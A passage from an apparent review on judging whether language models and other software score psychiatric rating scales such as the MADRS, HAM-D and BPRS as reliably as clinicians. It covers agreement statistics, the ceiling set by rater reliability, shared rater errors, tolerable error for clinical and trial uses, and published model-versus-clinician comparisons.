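Omoumi and Obuchowski warn against treating the current method as the truth. A new method often makes the same errors as the old one, which makes it look more accurate than it is. When the two disagree, the old method may be wrong. In one study of spinal scans, kappa between the old and new methods was as low as 0.39 for some findings. But the study did not report how consistently a single reader rated the same scans, so nobody could tell whether the new method or the readers caused the disagreement. Supporters of the human benchmark can likewise argue that a low kappa between symptom-rating software and clinicians is no reason to reject the software if the clinicians agree just as poorly with one another.

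A new method must also do everything doctors used the old one to do. A shortened spinal scan, for example, must show bone marrow disease as well as worn discs. Software that matches clinicians on the MADRS total can replace their scoring, but not an interview in which a clinician might notice that a patient is confused or in danger.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test compares the machine with each human in turn to see which better represents the rest of the group. Suppose Dr Lee, Dr Moss and a third clinician, Dr Shah, score Anna's concentration as 4, 2 and 4, and the machine gives 4. The researchers first leave out Dr Moss. The machine matches the two remaining clinicians and Dr Moss is two points away from both, so the machine wins. When they leave out Dr Lee, she and the machine tie because both gave 4.

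The researchers repeat this for every patient. For each clinician, they calculate the share of patients for whom the machine did at least as well, $\rho^f$, and the share for whom the clinician did at least as well, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both. The hypothesis to reject is

$$\rho^f \le \rho^h-\varepsilon$$

A paired t-test, corrected for multiple comparisons, determines whether the machine beats each clinician. The machine passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. They suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for paid online crowd workers.

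A machine can "beat" a clinician without being better. Suppose that among 100 patients, the machine is closer to the group for 30, Dr Moss is closer for 30, and they tie on 40. The machine beats Dr Moss with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.006), but not with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.10). Suppose instead that there are 400 patients, and Dr Moss is closer for 140 and the machine for 100. The machine still beats him with a margin of 0.2, because the larger sample gives stronger evidence that its shortfall is within the margin.

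A machine can also do better than any single clinician on this test. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal machine would predict the average of the group's scores, or the majority's choice if the ratings are categories. Requiring a machine to match human raters therefore sets a minimum that developers can still aim to exceed.

### Which humans, and how large a margin?

A machine with an ICC of 0.60 against clinicians would compare poorly with the experienced HAM-D raters who had practised together (0.93) but well with those who had not (0.55). Researchers who want their software to pass could therefore choose raters who agree poorly with each other.

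Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask researchers to describe the raters, report how well they agree, publish their ratings, and use a smaller margin when agreement is low. ETS, the testing organisation where Williamson and colleagues worked, advises that human essay raters pass a qualifying test against scores agreed by experts and that supervisors keep checking them afterwards. Researchers could also require this of both the clinicians and the software in a comparison.

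Supporters could also reply that the software should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the rating. If a trial would use raters who had never practised together, software that outperforms them is an improvement. This is a good reason for that trial to use the software, but it would not justify advertising that the software is as reliable as trained clinicians.

The choice of margin is harder to defend. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Their recommended margins lie between these values, where the choice can determine whether a model passes.

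The two groups also adjust the margin in opposite directions. Calderon and colleagues allow the largest margin when software is compared with experts, because replacing experts saves the most money. Omar and colleagues allow the smallest margin where raters agree most, which should usually be where they are well trained. Software tested against well-trained psychiatrists would therefore get a large margin under Calderon's rule and a small one under Omar's.

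Supporters can answer that every standard needs a threshold, and they are right that setting it before the study prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their results. But agreement between human raters cannot by itself show how much worse than a clinician a machine can safely be.

Another weakness of Omar and colleagues' margin is that it grows as human raters agree less. In their simulations, a machine that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. That keeps out random answers, but 0.2 would be a very low standard for deciding who enters a drug trial.

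### Making the comparison fair

The human and machine figures should come from the same patients and material and use the same statistic. Each of these tests analyzes human and machine ratings of the same patients together, which is a clear advantage over borrowing a human benchmark from an older study. However, researchers still have to make sure the clinicians do not watch a video while the software reads only a transcript.

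As in the aphasia study, a machine gains an unfair advantage if researchers compare it with a panel but compare the human raters with one another. If single clinicians correlate 0.60 with one another, a machine as accurate as one clinician will also correlate 0.60 with each of them, but 0.70 with the average of three. The Texas rules risk giving software a similar advantage because they compare it with a final score that an expert may have corrected, but compare the human readers with each other.

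The alternative annotator test can give misleading results when a symptom is rare. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts rated the consistency of computer-written summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on this item, while most other models failed. Yet across all the dataset's items, its scores correlated only 0.12 with the experts'. Software that scored every patient 1 on a rarely present BPRS symptom could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the less common scores. A chance-corrected measure, such as the one Omar and colleagues use, also helps.

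A machine can also match a group of raters as a whole while disagreeing with some of them. Omar and colleagues tested for this using safety ratings of a chatbot's replies from annotators in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against all the annotators together, but three of them failed among Latinx annotators, and only one passed in every group. American and British psychiatrists once differed over schizophrenia, and software could similarly match a mixed panel while following the habits of one country's clinicians. Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately in each group, which in this case would require at least three clinicians from each country to rate every patient.

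## The case that human agreement is too low a standard

If two clinicians' MADRS totals correlate 0.70 with each other, software can still correlate better than 0.70 with either clinician. Many researchers assume it cannot, so they treat agreement between human raters as the best result a machine could achieve. This mistake makes the human benchmark look far more demanding than it is.

Suppose Anna's true total is 26. Dr Lee gives her 29 and Dr Moss gives her 23, so they differ by six points, but a machine that gives 26 differs from each of them by three. With some patients, both clinicians err in the same direction and their scores are closer to each other than to the machine's. Over many patients, though, a perfect machine agrees with each clinician better than they agree with each other, because it adds no error. If each clinician's typical error is 2.5 points and the errors are independent,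 two clinicians typically differ by 3.5 points, while the machine differs from either one by 2.5.

### The real ceiling

A clinician's score $H$ is the true score $T$ plus an error. If the machine's score $M$ is unrelated to that error, it can vary together with $H$ only through $T$, so the covariance of $M$ and $H$ equals the covariance of $M$ and $T$. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations:

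$$\text{Cor}(M,H)=\text{Cor}(M,T)\times\sqrt{R_1}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reliability of one clinician's score. This is called the attenuation formula because error in $H$ weakens (attenuates) its correlation with everything else. Supporters of the human benchmark rearrange the formula to show that a machine that matches human agreement is as accurate as one clinician.

A machine that measured the true score perfectly would correlate $\sqrt{R_1}$ with one clinician's ratings, where $R_1$ is the reliability of a single clinician. If that reliability is 0.70, the ceiling is therefore 0.84 rather than 0.70. The mean of three such clinicians has a reliability of 0.875 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and a perfect machine would correlate 0.94 with it.

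| Machine | Correlation with the true score | With one clinician | With the mean of three clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as one clinician | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| As accurate as the mean of three | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The gap between parity and the ceiling widens as clinicians become less reliable. At a reliability of 0.90 the ceiling is 0.95, so a machine that matches human agreement has little room to improve. At 0.50 the ceiling is 0.71, and such a machine accounts for only half the variance in true scores.

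### Machines that agree with people better than people do

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that human agreement is a ceiling on machine performance. They quote six papers on language-processing software that make the claim. None cited a source, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. A study of a language model that scores the BPRS has since repeated the claim. One of the six papers says that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". This version is closer to the truth, since unreliable ratings do limit a machine's measured performance, but the limit is the square root of reliability.

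Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above human agreement on tasks such as finding heart attacks in medical records. The median system score was 0.84, and the median human agreement was 0.75. Part of that gap may be statistical, because most of the comparisons scored the systems with a measure of accuracy that does not correct for chance, while human agreement is often reported as kappa, which does. The two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text, but not when there are only two possible answers.

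In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided this problem by using the same statistic for both comparisons. They simulated two raters who sorted cases into two classes. Each rater was more likely to choose one class as a measured feature of the case increased, but sometimes chose the less likely class. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels. On 100 new cases, the model agreed with the raters more (average kappa about 0.35) than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.16), because it always chose the more likely class.

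The two simulated raters followed identical rules, so they could equally represent one rater on two occasions. A machine's ratings can therefore match Dr Moss's more closely than his own repeat ratings do.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the raters were, how far their thresholds differed, whether the model answered randomly in borderline cases, and how much the raters relied on a feature unavailable to the model. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the raters used information the model lacked, and in seven the model also answered with some randomness. For the same reason, software that reads only a transcript could do worse than clinicians who see the patient.

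Real data show why the choice of human figure matters. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) compares scoring programs with the combined score of two human raters, which is more reliable than either score alone. Uto calculates that a perfect program would reach an agreement of $\sqrt{R_2}$ with the combined score, and a program with the errors of one human rater would reach $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ is the reliability of a single rater and $R_2$ is the reliability of the combined score. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for some of the essays, including those for BERT, an early language model that Uto trained to score them.

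| Essays | Between the two humans | BERT | Program as accurate as one human | Perfect program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, topic 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| School essays, topic 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| School essays, topic 5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| English learners' essays, average of six traits | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

BERT seemed to beat the humans on topic 5 and on the learners' essays, but it was less accurate there than a single human rater. On topic 1, it was more accurate than a single rater. A stronger program reached 0.86 on that topic, although its developers used a slightly different setup. No program came close to the ceiling on every topic, so developers who stopped once their program matched human agreement would have given up a great deal of accuracy.

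The ceiling claim has had practical downsides too. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected new word-similarity ratings partly because models had reached human agreement on the older sets, which might still have been useful for telling good models from better ones.

### Judging machines against a panel

Critics of the human benchmark therefore propose comparing machines with a panel of clinicians. A machine's agreement with the panel must then be compared with that of a clinician outside the panel, which is 0.78 for a panel of three when each clinician has a reliability of 0.70.

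Panels are expensive, but researchers can estimate a machine's accuracy against the true score without convening one for every patient. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE}=1-\frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\sigma_T^2}$$

PRMSE is 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for one that does no better than giving every patient the average score. Nobody can observe the true score $T$, but two independent ratings of some of the patients are enough to estimate the size of the clinicians' errors. Suppose clinicians' MADRS totals have a variance of 100, and the squared difference between two clinicians averages 40. Each clinician then has an error variance of 20, which leaves 80 for the true scores. If the squared difference between the machine and a clinician averages 30, the clinician's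 error accounts for 20 of that and the machine's for 10. The machine's PRMSE is therefore 1 − 10/80, or 0.88, and a clinician's is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.

Loukina and colleagues tested the usual statistics on simulated scores for 10,000 answers. One machine's scores correlated 0.69 with the average of two raters when the raters were poor and 0.86 when they were good, although the machine's scores were the same in both cases. Subtracting human agreement did not remove the effect of rater quality. The machine's correlation exceeded human agreement by 0.30 with the poor raters and by only 0.05 with the good ones.

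Researchers already use PRMSE for AI graders of school work. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) suggests comparing a grader's PRMSE with that of a second human rater. The comparison is sensible, but it does not settle how high a grader's PRMSE should be, and Casabianca and colleagues note that no minimum is widely accepted.

When a scale sorts patients into categories, researchers can instead calculate limits on how accurate the clinicians and the machine are. Suppose two clinicians judge whether a symptom is present, and each is independently right 90% of the time. Both are then right for 81% of patients, so they agree at least that often. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, reverse this reasoning. If equally accurate raters agree on 81% of patients, each is right at most 90% of the time. The machine's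 agreement with the panel's majority gives a minimum for its own accuracy, as long as, when the majority is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. Under that condition, a machine that matched the majority for 93% of patients would be more accurate than the average clinician.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a task in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They estimated that the average person was right at most 88% of the time, while the best program matched the combined human answer on 92% of the test items.

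The attenuation formula shows that a machine could beat a single clinician, but not that it should have to before anyone uses it. Still, it is reasonable to expect more from software because it does not get tired or bored, and old evidence from clinical psychology supports this.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality questionnaires. For each psychologist, he built a simple formula that predicted that psychologist's judgements from the questionnaire's 11 scale scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the formulas, yet their predictions correlated 0.31 with those diagnoses on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgements. The formulas applied each psychologist's rules more consistently than the psychologist did. The gain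 was small, and the average judgement of all 29 psychologists had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these calculations assume that the machine's errors are independent of the clinicians', and often they are not. If the interviewer never asks Anna about suicidal thoughts, every clinician who reads the transcript may score that item 0, and so may the software. Clinicians who trained together may share a mistaken rule, which software can learn from their ratings or from clinicians' writing. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that language models, though often more consistent than human raters, may reproduce systematic biases.

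Averaging over a panel does not remove a shared mistake. Suppose the variance in clinicians' scores is 100, of which 60 comes from how ill patients actually are, 15 from mistakes that all clinicians make about the same patients, and 25 from individual errors. Two clinicians will then correlate 0.75. Compare two machines, one that repeats the shared mistakes but makes no others, and one that measures severity exactly:

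| Machine | Correlation with actual severity | With one clinician | With the mean of very many clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the shared mistakes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Measures severity exactly | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The worse machine agrees better with clinicians, and it looks perfect when compared with a large panel. Psychometrics would also count it as perfect, because the "true score" includes the mistakes that clinicians share. Uto acknowledges that biases shared by raters can make the real ceiling lower than the one he calculates. In this example, the attenuation formula gives a ceiling of 0.87, but a machine that was never wrong would reach only 0.77.

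Goldberg's psychologists probably shared mistakes of this kind. Averaging their 29 judgements should remove most of the random error, yet the average still correlated only 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula that added and subtracted five of the questionnaire's scales reached 0.44. The psychologists had the same scores, so much of the shortfall must have come from how they interpreted them.

Shared mistakes also make it hard to interpret agreement above the human level. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels and with a language model on 95.7%. If each label had two possible values and all errors were independent, the experts would be right about 96% of the time and the model more than 99%. If the experts and the model made some of the same mistakes, both would be less accurate than these estimates.

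A machine can also agree more with a rater by copying that rater's habits. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) cites a study in which software trained on one person's labels agreed much better with that person than with another. It also cites simulations in which a human coder and a program both overused the same category. The program looked more accurate than it was because the two often matched on wrong answers. If Dr Moss scores nearly everyone's concentration as 2, software that learns this habit from him will match his scores without judging concentration any better.

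Raters on a panel may agree by luck. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that raters always agree on easy cases and toss a coin on hard ones. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, their kappa can be a respectable 0.80, but as many as 125 of the agreements could be luck. Five raters are much less likely to all agree by luck. A study that uses consensus as its reference should therefore report both the raters' kappa and how many of them had to agree.

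### Replies to the objection

Clinicians can share a mistake, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a panel's ratings as the truth, but it is not a reason to use human agreement as the standard instead. A machine that agrees with clinicians only as well as they agree with each other may have both the shared mistake and as much random error as a single clinician. Comparing it with a panel at least exposes the random error.

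Researchers can also make the errors more independent. They can choose clinicians who trained in different places and whose ratings were not used to develop the software. Some patients could have a second interview with another clinician, so that a question missed in the first interview does not distort every score. Comparing the software's score from the first interview with the clinician's score from the second would show how much of their agreement came from scoring the same transcript. Any change in the patient between interviews would lower that agreement too, so a fair comparison needs two clinicians who score separate interviews.

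Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer a different explanation for why people and machines have trouble with the same cases. They and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies, using identical instructions. When two of the humans agreed, the models matched the third on 81% to 89% of texts, depending on how reliable the humans were on that task, but when the two disagreed, the models matched the third on only about 65%. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the lower rate mainly to ambiguous texts and instructions, and argue that a human label should not automatically override a model's.

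Their evidence shows that the same texts are difficult for people and models, but not that both make the same mistakes. Dr Lee and a machine might both misjudge Anna's concentration item, one scoring it too high and the other too low. Opposite errors like these do not inflate agreement. Clearer rules can also reduce them. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, chance-corrected agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. A clearer anchor on a symptom scale might therefore help more than a larger panel.

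Neither a panel nor a clearer rule will reveal a mistake that every clinician makes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of cases with known answers to check whether the assumptions about errors hold. Such cases are hard to find in psychiatry, but actors or virtual patients with a fixed symptom profile come close. The five clinicians who interviewed virtual patients agreed well but mostly scored above the intended MADRS totals. If they had been the reference panel, a machine that gave the intended scores would have seemed to score several points too low. Researchers would first have to check that the performances match the intended scores.

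## The case for judging a rater by the error its use can bear

If Dr Moss takes over from Dr Lee halfway through Anna's treatment and tends to score four points lower, Anna will seem to have improved by about four points even if her symptoms haven't changed. If he scores every patient in a drug trial, the same habit has no effect on the difference between drug and placebo. The same error can therefore matter for one use of a score and be harmless in another. On this view, software is good enough if its errors are small enough for a stated purpose, whether or not it matches clinicians.

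The FDA, the US drug regulator, applies this idea to the measures used in drug trials. It calls a measure "fit-for-purpose" when the evidence behind it is sufficient for its "context of use". It finalised its guidance on choosing such measures, *Patient-Focused Drug Development*, in October 2025.

| Use of the score | Effect of random error | Effect of a constant offset |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a drug with placebo | The trial needs more patients | None, if the same rater scores both groups |
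| Admitting patients to a trial | Some patients fall on the wrong side of the cut-off | Too many or too few patients qualify |
| Following one patient | Small improvements look like chance | None, if the same rater scores every visit |
| Reporting how ill a clinic's patients are on average | Very little, if there are many patients | The average is wrong by the whole offset |

### How far one patient's score must move

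An ICC does not tell Anna's doctor whether a drop of six points means that she is better. For that, the doctor needs the size of the errors in points. de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give two formulas:

$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1-R} \qquad SDC = 1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times SEM$$

The standard error of measurement (SEM) depends on the standard deviation of the patients' scores ($SD$) and the reliability ($R$). The smallest detectable change (SDC), calculated as 1.96 × √2 × SEM, is the change beyond which random error becomes an unlikely explanation. The √2 accounts for error in both the earlier and the later score, and the 1.96 sets the threshold so that only 5% of unchanged patients would cross it by chance.

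With a standard deviation of 7 and an ICC of 0.80, the standard error is 3.1 points and the smallest detectable change is about 8.7. An ICC of 0.90 lowers these to 2.2 and 6.1. If Anna's HAM-D total falls from 24 to 18 and the ICC is 0.80, her doctor can't rule out chance, because error alone would change the scores of about one in six stable patients by six points or more.

The 5% is a convention, and a doctor deciding whether to keep Anna on the same dose might accept weaker evidence. If the doctor can tolerate a false alarm in one of every five unchanged patients, the threshold falls from 8.7 points to 5.7.

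The ICC in these formulas should reflect every source of error that will occur in practice. de Vet and colleagues recommend test-retest reliability in stable patients for judging change. An ICC from two people who scored the same recording leaves out differences between interviews, so the smallest detectable change calculated from it is too small.

### How large a change matters

A rater suits this use if the smallest detectable change is no larger than the smallest change that matters. Researchers usually estimate the smallest change that matters by comparing changes in score with a separate judgement of whether patients have improved.

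Hengartner and Plöderl (2021), in *Estimates of the minimal important difference to evaluate the clinical significance*, found estimates from 3 to 8 points for the HAM-D and considered 3 to 5 the most accurate. Joanna Moncrieff and Irving Kirsch proposed a higher figure in *Empirically derived criteria cast doubt on the clinical significance of antidepressant-placebo differences* (2015), where they compared HAM-D scores with clinicians' overall impressions of improvement. A 3-point improvement corresponded to "no change", and clinicians rated patients as minimally improved only at about 7 points.

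The formulas can be turned round to give the reliability that each threshold requires:

| Smallest change that matters (HAM-D points) | Largest tolerable standard error (points) | ICC needed if the standard deviation is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.87 |

The last column applies only to groups with this spread of scores, because a narrower range lowers the ICC. The tolerable error in points is the same for any group. In a group with this spread, clinicians who reached an ICC of 0.937, the average in the HAM-D meta-analysis, could detect a change of five points but not of four. Software that matched them would also be unable to detect a four-point change, so matching clinicians may not be enough.

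Software may also not need to match human raters. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, an analysis of a digital treatment for depression, puts a meaningful improvement on the MADRS at 8 points when clinicians judge severity. Detecting an improvement of that size requires a standard error of at most 2.9 points. The raters in Targum and Catania's trials had standard errors of 2.2 to 2.6 points when they scored the same interviews, so software could be somewhat less accurate and still detect it.

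Some researchers have suggested treating one standard error of measurement as the smallest important change. This would be a poor standard for raters because it would give the less accurate rater a larger tolerance (3.1 points at an ICC of 0.80, but 2.2 at 0.90). de Vet and colleagues also show that the two quantities often differ. In the studies they cite, the smallest important change ranged from about 1 to 2.6 standard errors, partly because some studies defined it as a slight improvement and others as a much larger one.

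### What unreliable ratings cost a trial

Antidepressants lower HAM-D scores by only 2.07 points more than placebo does, and MADRS scores by 2.99, according to the meta-analysis *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*. A trial can detect a two-point difference between groups because random errors largely cancel in an average, even though no clinician could detect a two-point change in Anna.

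*Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, divides the smallest detectable change for one person by √n to get the figure for a group of n people, so 8.7 points for one person becomes 0.87 for a group of 100. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* similarly found that the smallest detectable change on a headache questionnaire was 15 to 28 points for one patient but 3 to 8 for a group.

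These group figures cover measurement error alone. A trial also has to allow for real differences between patients, and the usual formula for the number of patients in each group includes both:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_X^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the observed scores. The 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Since the observed variance is the true variance divided by reliability, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to reliability.

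Suppose a trial is designed to detect a two-point difference, and its scores have a standard deviation of 7 and a reliability of 0.90. It needs about 192 patients in each group. If reliability falls to 0.70 and the patients' true scores vary as much as before, the variance of the measured scores rises from 49 to 63. The trial then needs about 247 patients per group, which is 29% more, or roughly 110 extra patients in total. *Penny-wise and pound-foolish* (Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko, 2000) gives the same relationship in reverse, with 22% fewer patients needed when reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

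Whether 29% more patients is too many depends partly on what they cost. Woolf, Pedder and colleagues, in *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, argue that cheaper but noisier measures can be the better choice in large, simple trials. Suppose clinicians' ratings cost $500 per patient and have a reliability of 0.90, while software costs $20 per patient and has a reliability of 0.70. If everything else costs $1,000 per patient, a trial that needs 200 patients with clinicians costs $300,000, while the equivalent trial with software needs 257 patients and costs about $262,000. If everything else costs $10,000 per patient, the trial with software costs about $475,000 more than the one with clinicians. Perkins and colleagues stress that a larger trial also exposes more people to the risks of an experimental drug.

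A trial could also average the software's scores with its clinicians' scores. If each has a reliability of 0.70 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.82, and the trial needs 15% fewer patients than it would with either score alone.

### Errors that more patients cannot fix

A larger trial compensates only for random error. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2018) shows how other errors affect the estimated benefit of a treatment. A constant offset cancels when the groups are compared, but an error proportional to the score does not. If software reports only 80% of every real difference, a two-point benefit appears as 1.6 points.

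Errors that differ between the groups do the most harm. Nab and colleagues simulated a trial in which iron supplements raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. When the blood test read 5% too high in the treated group only, the apparent benefit nearly doubled, to 13.3. When the supplement had no effect, 48% of the simulated trials still showed one. A similar error could hide a drug's benefit if the drug makes patients drowsy and software scores the drowsiness as depression.

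Nab and colleagues suggest measuring a small separate group with both the cheap method and the preferred one to estimate such errors, then correcting the trial's result. For software, clinicians would also score some of the patients the software scores. If the errors might depend on treatment, the separate group has to include people on the drug and people on placebo.

An offset still matters if the software's scores determine who enters the trial. If those scores are too low, the trial takes longer to fill, and its result applies to more severely ill patients than its protocol describes.

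### Sensitivity to change

Raters who agree well at one visit may still measure improvement poorly. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 7 and an ICC of 0.80 at each of two visits, and correlate 0.50 between visits. The error variance is 9.8 at each visit, so the change between visits has an error variance of 19.6. The total variance of the change is 49, so its reliability is 1 − 19.6/49, or only 0.60.

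This calculation assumes that errors at the two visits are unrelated, but software may well repeat its errors. If it scores Anna's lifelong habit of getting up at five as insomnia, it adds the same points at both visits, and the change in her score is still correct. But if it relies on the diagnosis of severe depression in her clinical notes, it may agree with clinicians before treatment and then miss her recovery because the diagnosis is still in the notes. Researchers cannot distinguish these two programs by their agreement with clinicians before treatment, so they have to compare the software's changes in score with clinicians' changes, both in patients who improved and in patients who did not.

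The choice of items matters too. *The Hamilton Rating Scales for Depression* (Carrozzino, Patierno and colleagues, 2020) describes several trials in which a six-item version of the HAM-D separated a drug from placebo and the 17-item version did not. In one, the short version showed a benefit of the antidepressant sertraline at all three doses. Its items are depressed mood, guilt, loss of interest, slowness, anxiety and tiredness. The full scale also covers appetite and sexual interest, which antidepressants themselves can affect. If Anna's mood improves by two points while the drug worsens her appetite and sexual interest by one point each, her 17-item total stays the same. Dr Lee, Dr Moss and the software could all agree perfectly on that total, but it would not show the improvement in her mood.

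The evidence for the short version is probably somewhat one-sided. Carrozzino and colleagues selected the studies they considered most representative from 35,473 search results, so they may have left out trials in which the short version did no better. *A Systematic Review of the Clinimetric Properties of the 6-Item Version* also ranks the short version above the 17-item HAM-D and the MADRS, but one of the reviewers was Per Bech, who introduced the short version.

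Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same patients. *A critical evaluation of QIDS-SR-16* re-examined a trial that had found no difference between psilocybin and the antidepressant escitalopram on a self-report questionnaire. With both measures on the same response scale, the standard error of the treatment comparison was 76% larger on that questionnaire than on the HAM-D. All else being equal, a trial using the questionnaire would need about three times as many patients to reach the same precision. Some of the extra spread may reflect real differences between patients rather than rating error.

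### Is the HAM-D worth reproducing?

In 2004, Bagby and colleagues concluded that the HAM-D was a flawed gold standard and that psychiatry should replace it. They objected that some items can add more points than others, that the scale omits some of the official diagnostic criteria for depression, and that raters agree poorly on many individual items. If they are right, software that reproduces clinicians' HAM-D totals exactly would still measure depression poorly.

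Carrozzino and colleagues defend the HAM-D on each point. Their answer on reliability is the most convincing, because raters agree much more closely when they use set questions and scoring rules. In one comparison, the ICC was 0.78 for the unstructured scale and 0.95 for a structured version. They also point out that the scale measures severity in people who already have a diagnosis, so it doesn't have to cover every diagnostic criterion.

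Their defence of unequally weighted items is weaker. They argue that doctors rightly give major symptoms more weight than minor ones. That justifies unequal weights in general, but not the ones Hamilton chose. Tiredness, one of the six core symptoms, can add at most two points, while excessive worry about one's health, which is not a core symptom, can add four.

Neither side thinks the original HAM-D should continue unchanged. Carrozzino and colleagues want researchers to stop using the unstructured version, and they recommend the six-item version or a longer interview, the Clinical Interview for Depression, for telling drugs from placebo. Bagby, in *Dr. Bagby and Colleagues Reply*, sees problems with simply adopting a short version and would prefer a new instrument. Developers would therefore do well to have software report every item, so that researchers can calculate whichever total they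 trust and check the items separately.

### The trouble with agreeing on a tolerance

Supporters of the human benchmark can reply that nobody agrees on how much error is tolerable. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence once treated a difference of three HAM-D points as clinically significant. Kirsch and two colleagues later called that too small and suggested seven. *One (effect) size does not fit at all* calls seven perplexing because it far exceeds the effect of most treatments in psychiatry and general medicine. In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch accepts that the three-point criterion was arbitrary and adds that the usual definitions of response and remission are too.

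Better data have not settled how large the smallest important change is. In the Mirai analysis, the meaningful improvement on the MADRS was 8 points by clinicians' judgement but about 11 by a patient questionnaire. *Assessment of minimum clinically important difference in symptoms and functionality*, a study of Japanese patients with depression, notes that researchers have not agreed on the best method. The smallest important change can also depend on how ill patients are at the start and whether they are improving or worsening.

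Moving the HAM-D threshold from seven points to three raises the required ICC from 0.87 to 0.98, so a developer could justify very different standards. The use may also change, as when a clinic adopts software that a company tested only for trials. Researchers understandably fall back on agreement among clinicians, which they can measure in the same study as the software without first deciding what counts as an important improvement.

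This is a serious difficulty when following single patients, but much less so in trials. Investigators already have to choose the difference they want to detect, and from that they can calculate how many extra patients a less reliable rater would require. The human benchmark also involves arbitrary choices, since somebody has to decide how far the software's reliability may fall below that of clinicians.

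Researchers can also report the error without agreeing on a tolerance. Lachin (2004), in *The role of measurement reliability in clinical trials*, recommends that trials rate a random sample of patients twice and publish the resulting reliability, as they do their statistical power. If trials also published the standard error in points, a clinic that cares about five-point changes and a trial looking for a two-point average difference could each judge the same software by its own needs.

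## Whether published comparisons show that language models match clinicians

In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models have come close to clinicians' agreement on symptom scores and sometimes exceeded it. But of eight such studies, only one clearly gave the model and the clinicians the same material on the same patients and compared them with the same statistic, and that material was psychiatrists' notes, not interviews.

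### An ICC of 0.73 that is really 0.57

Chen and colleagues used o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, to score the 24 BPRS items for people at high risk of psychosis. The prompt included the whole rating manual because the model could not reliably list the items without it. The main test used 374 English transcripts of semi-structured interviews, which cover a set list of psychotic symptoms but were not designed around the BPRS. A second test used 238 open interviews, which had no set list. The reference rating was a BPRS assessment from the same day as the interview.

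The human benchmark came from Hafkenscheid's 1993 study, in which clinicians interviewed patients separately. The single-rater figures in the table are recalculations.

| | Model, semi-structured interviews | Model, open interviews | Clinicians in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC as published | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.70 (form not stated) |
| Single-rater ICC | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.70 or 0.54 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.62 (same rater, two occasions) |
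| Median within-one-point concordance | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Average offset from the reference rating | −1.3 points | −10.4 points | |

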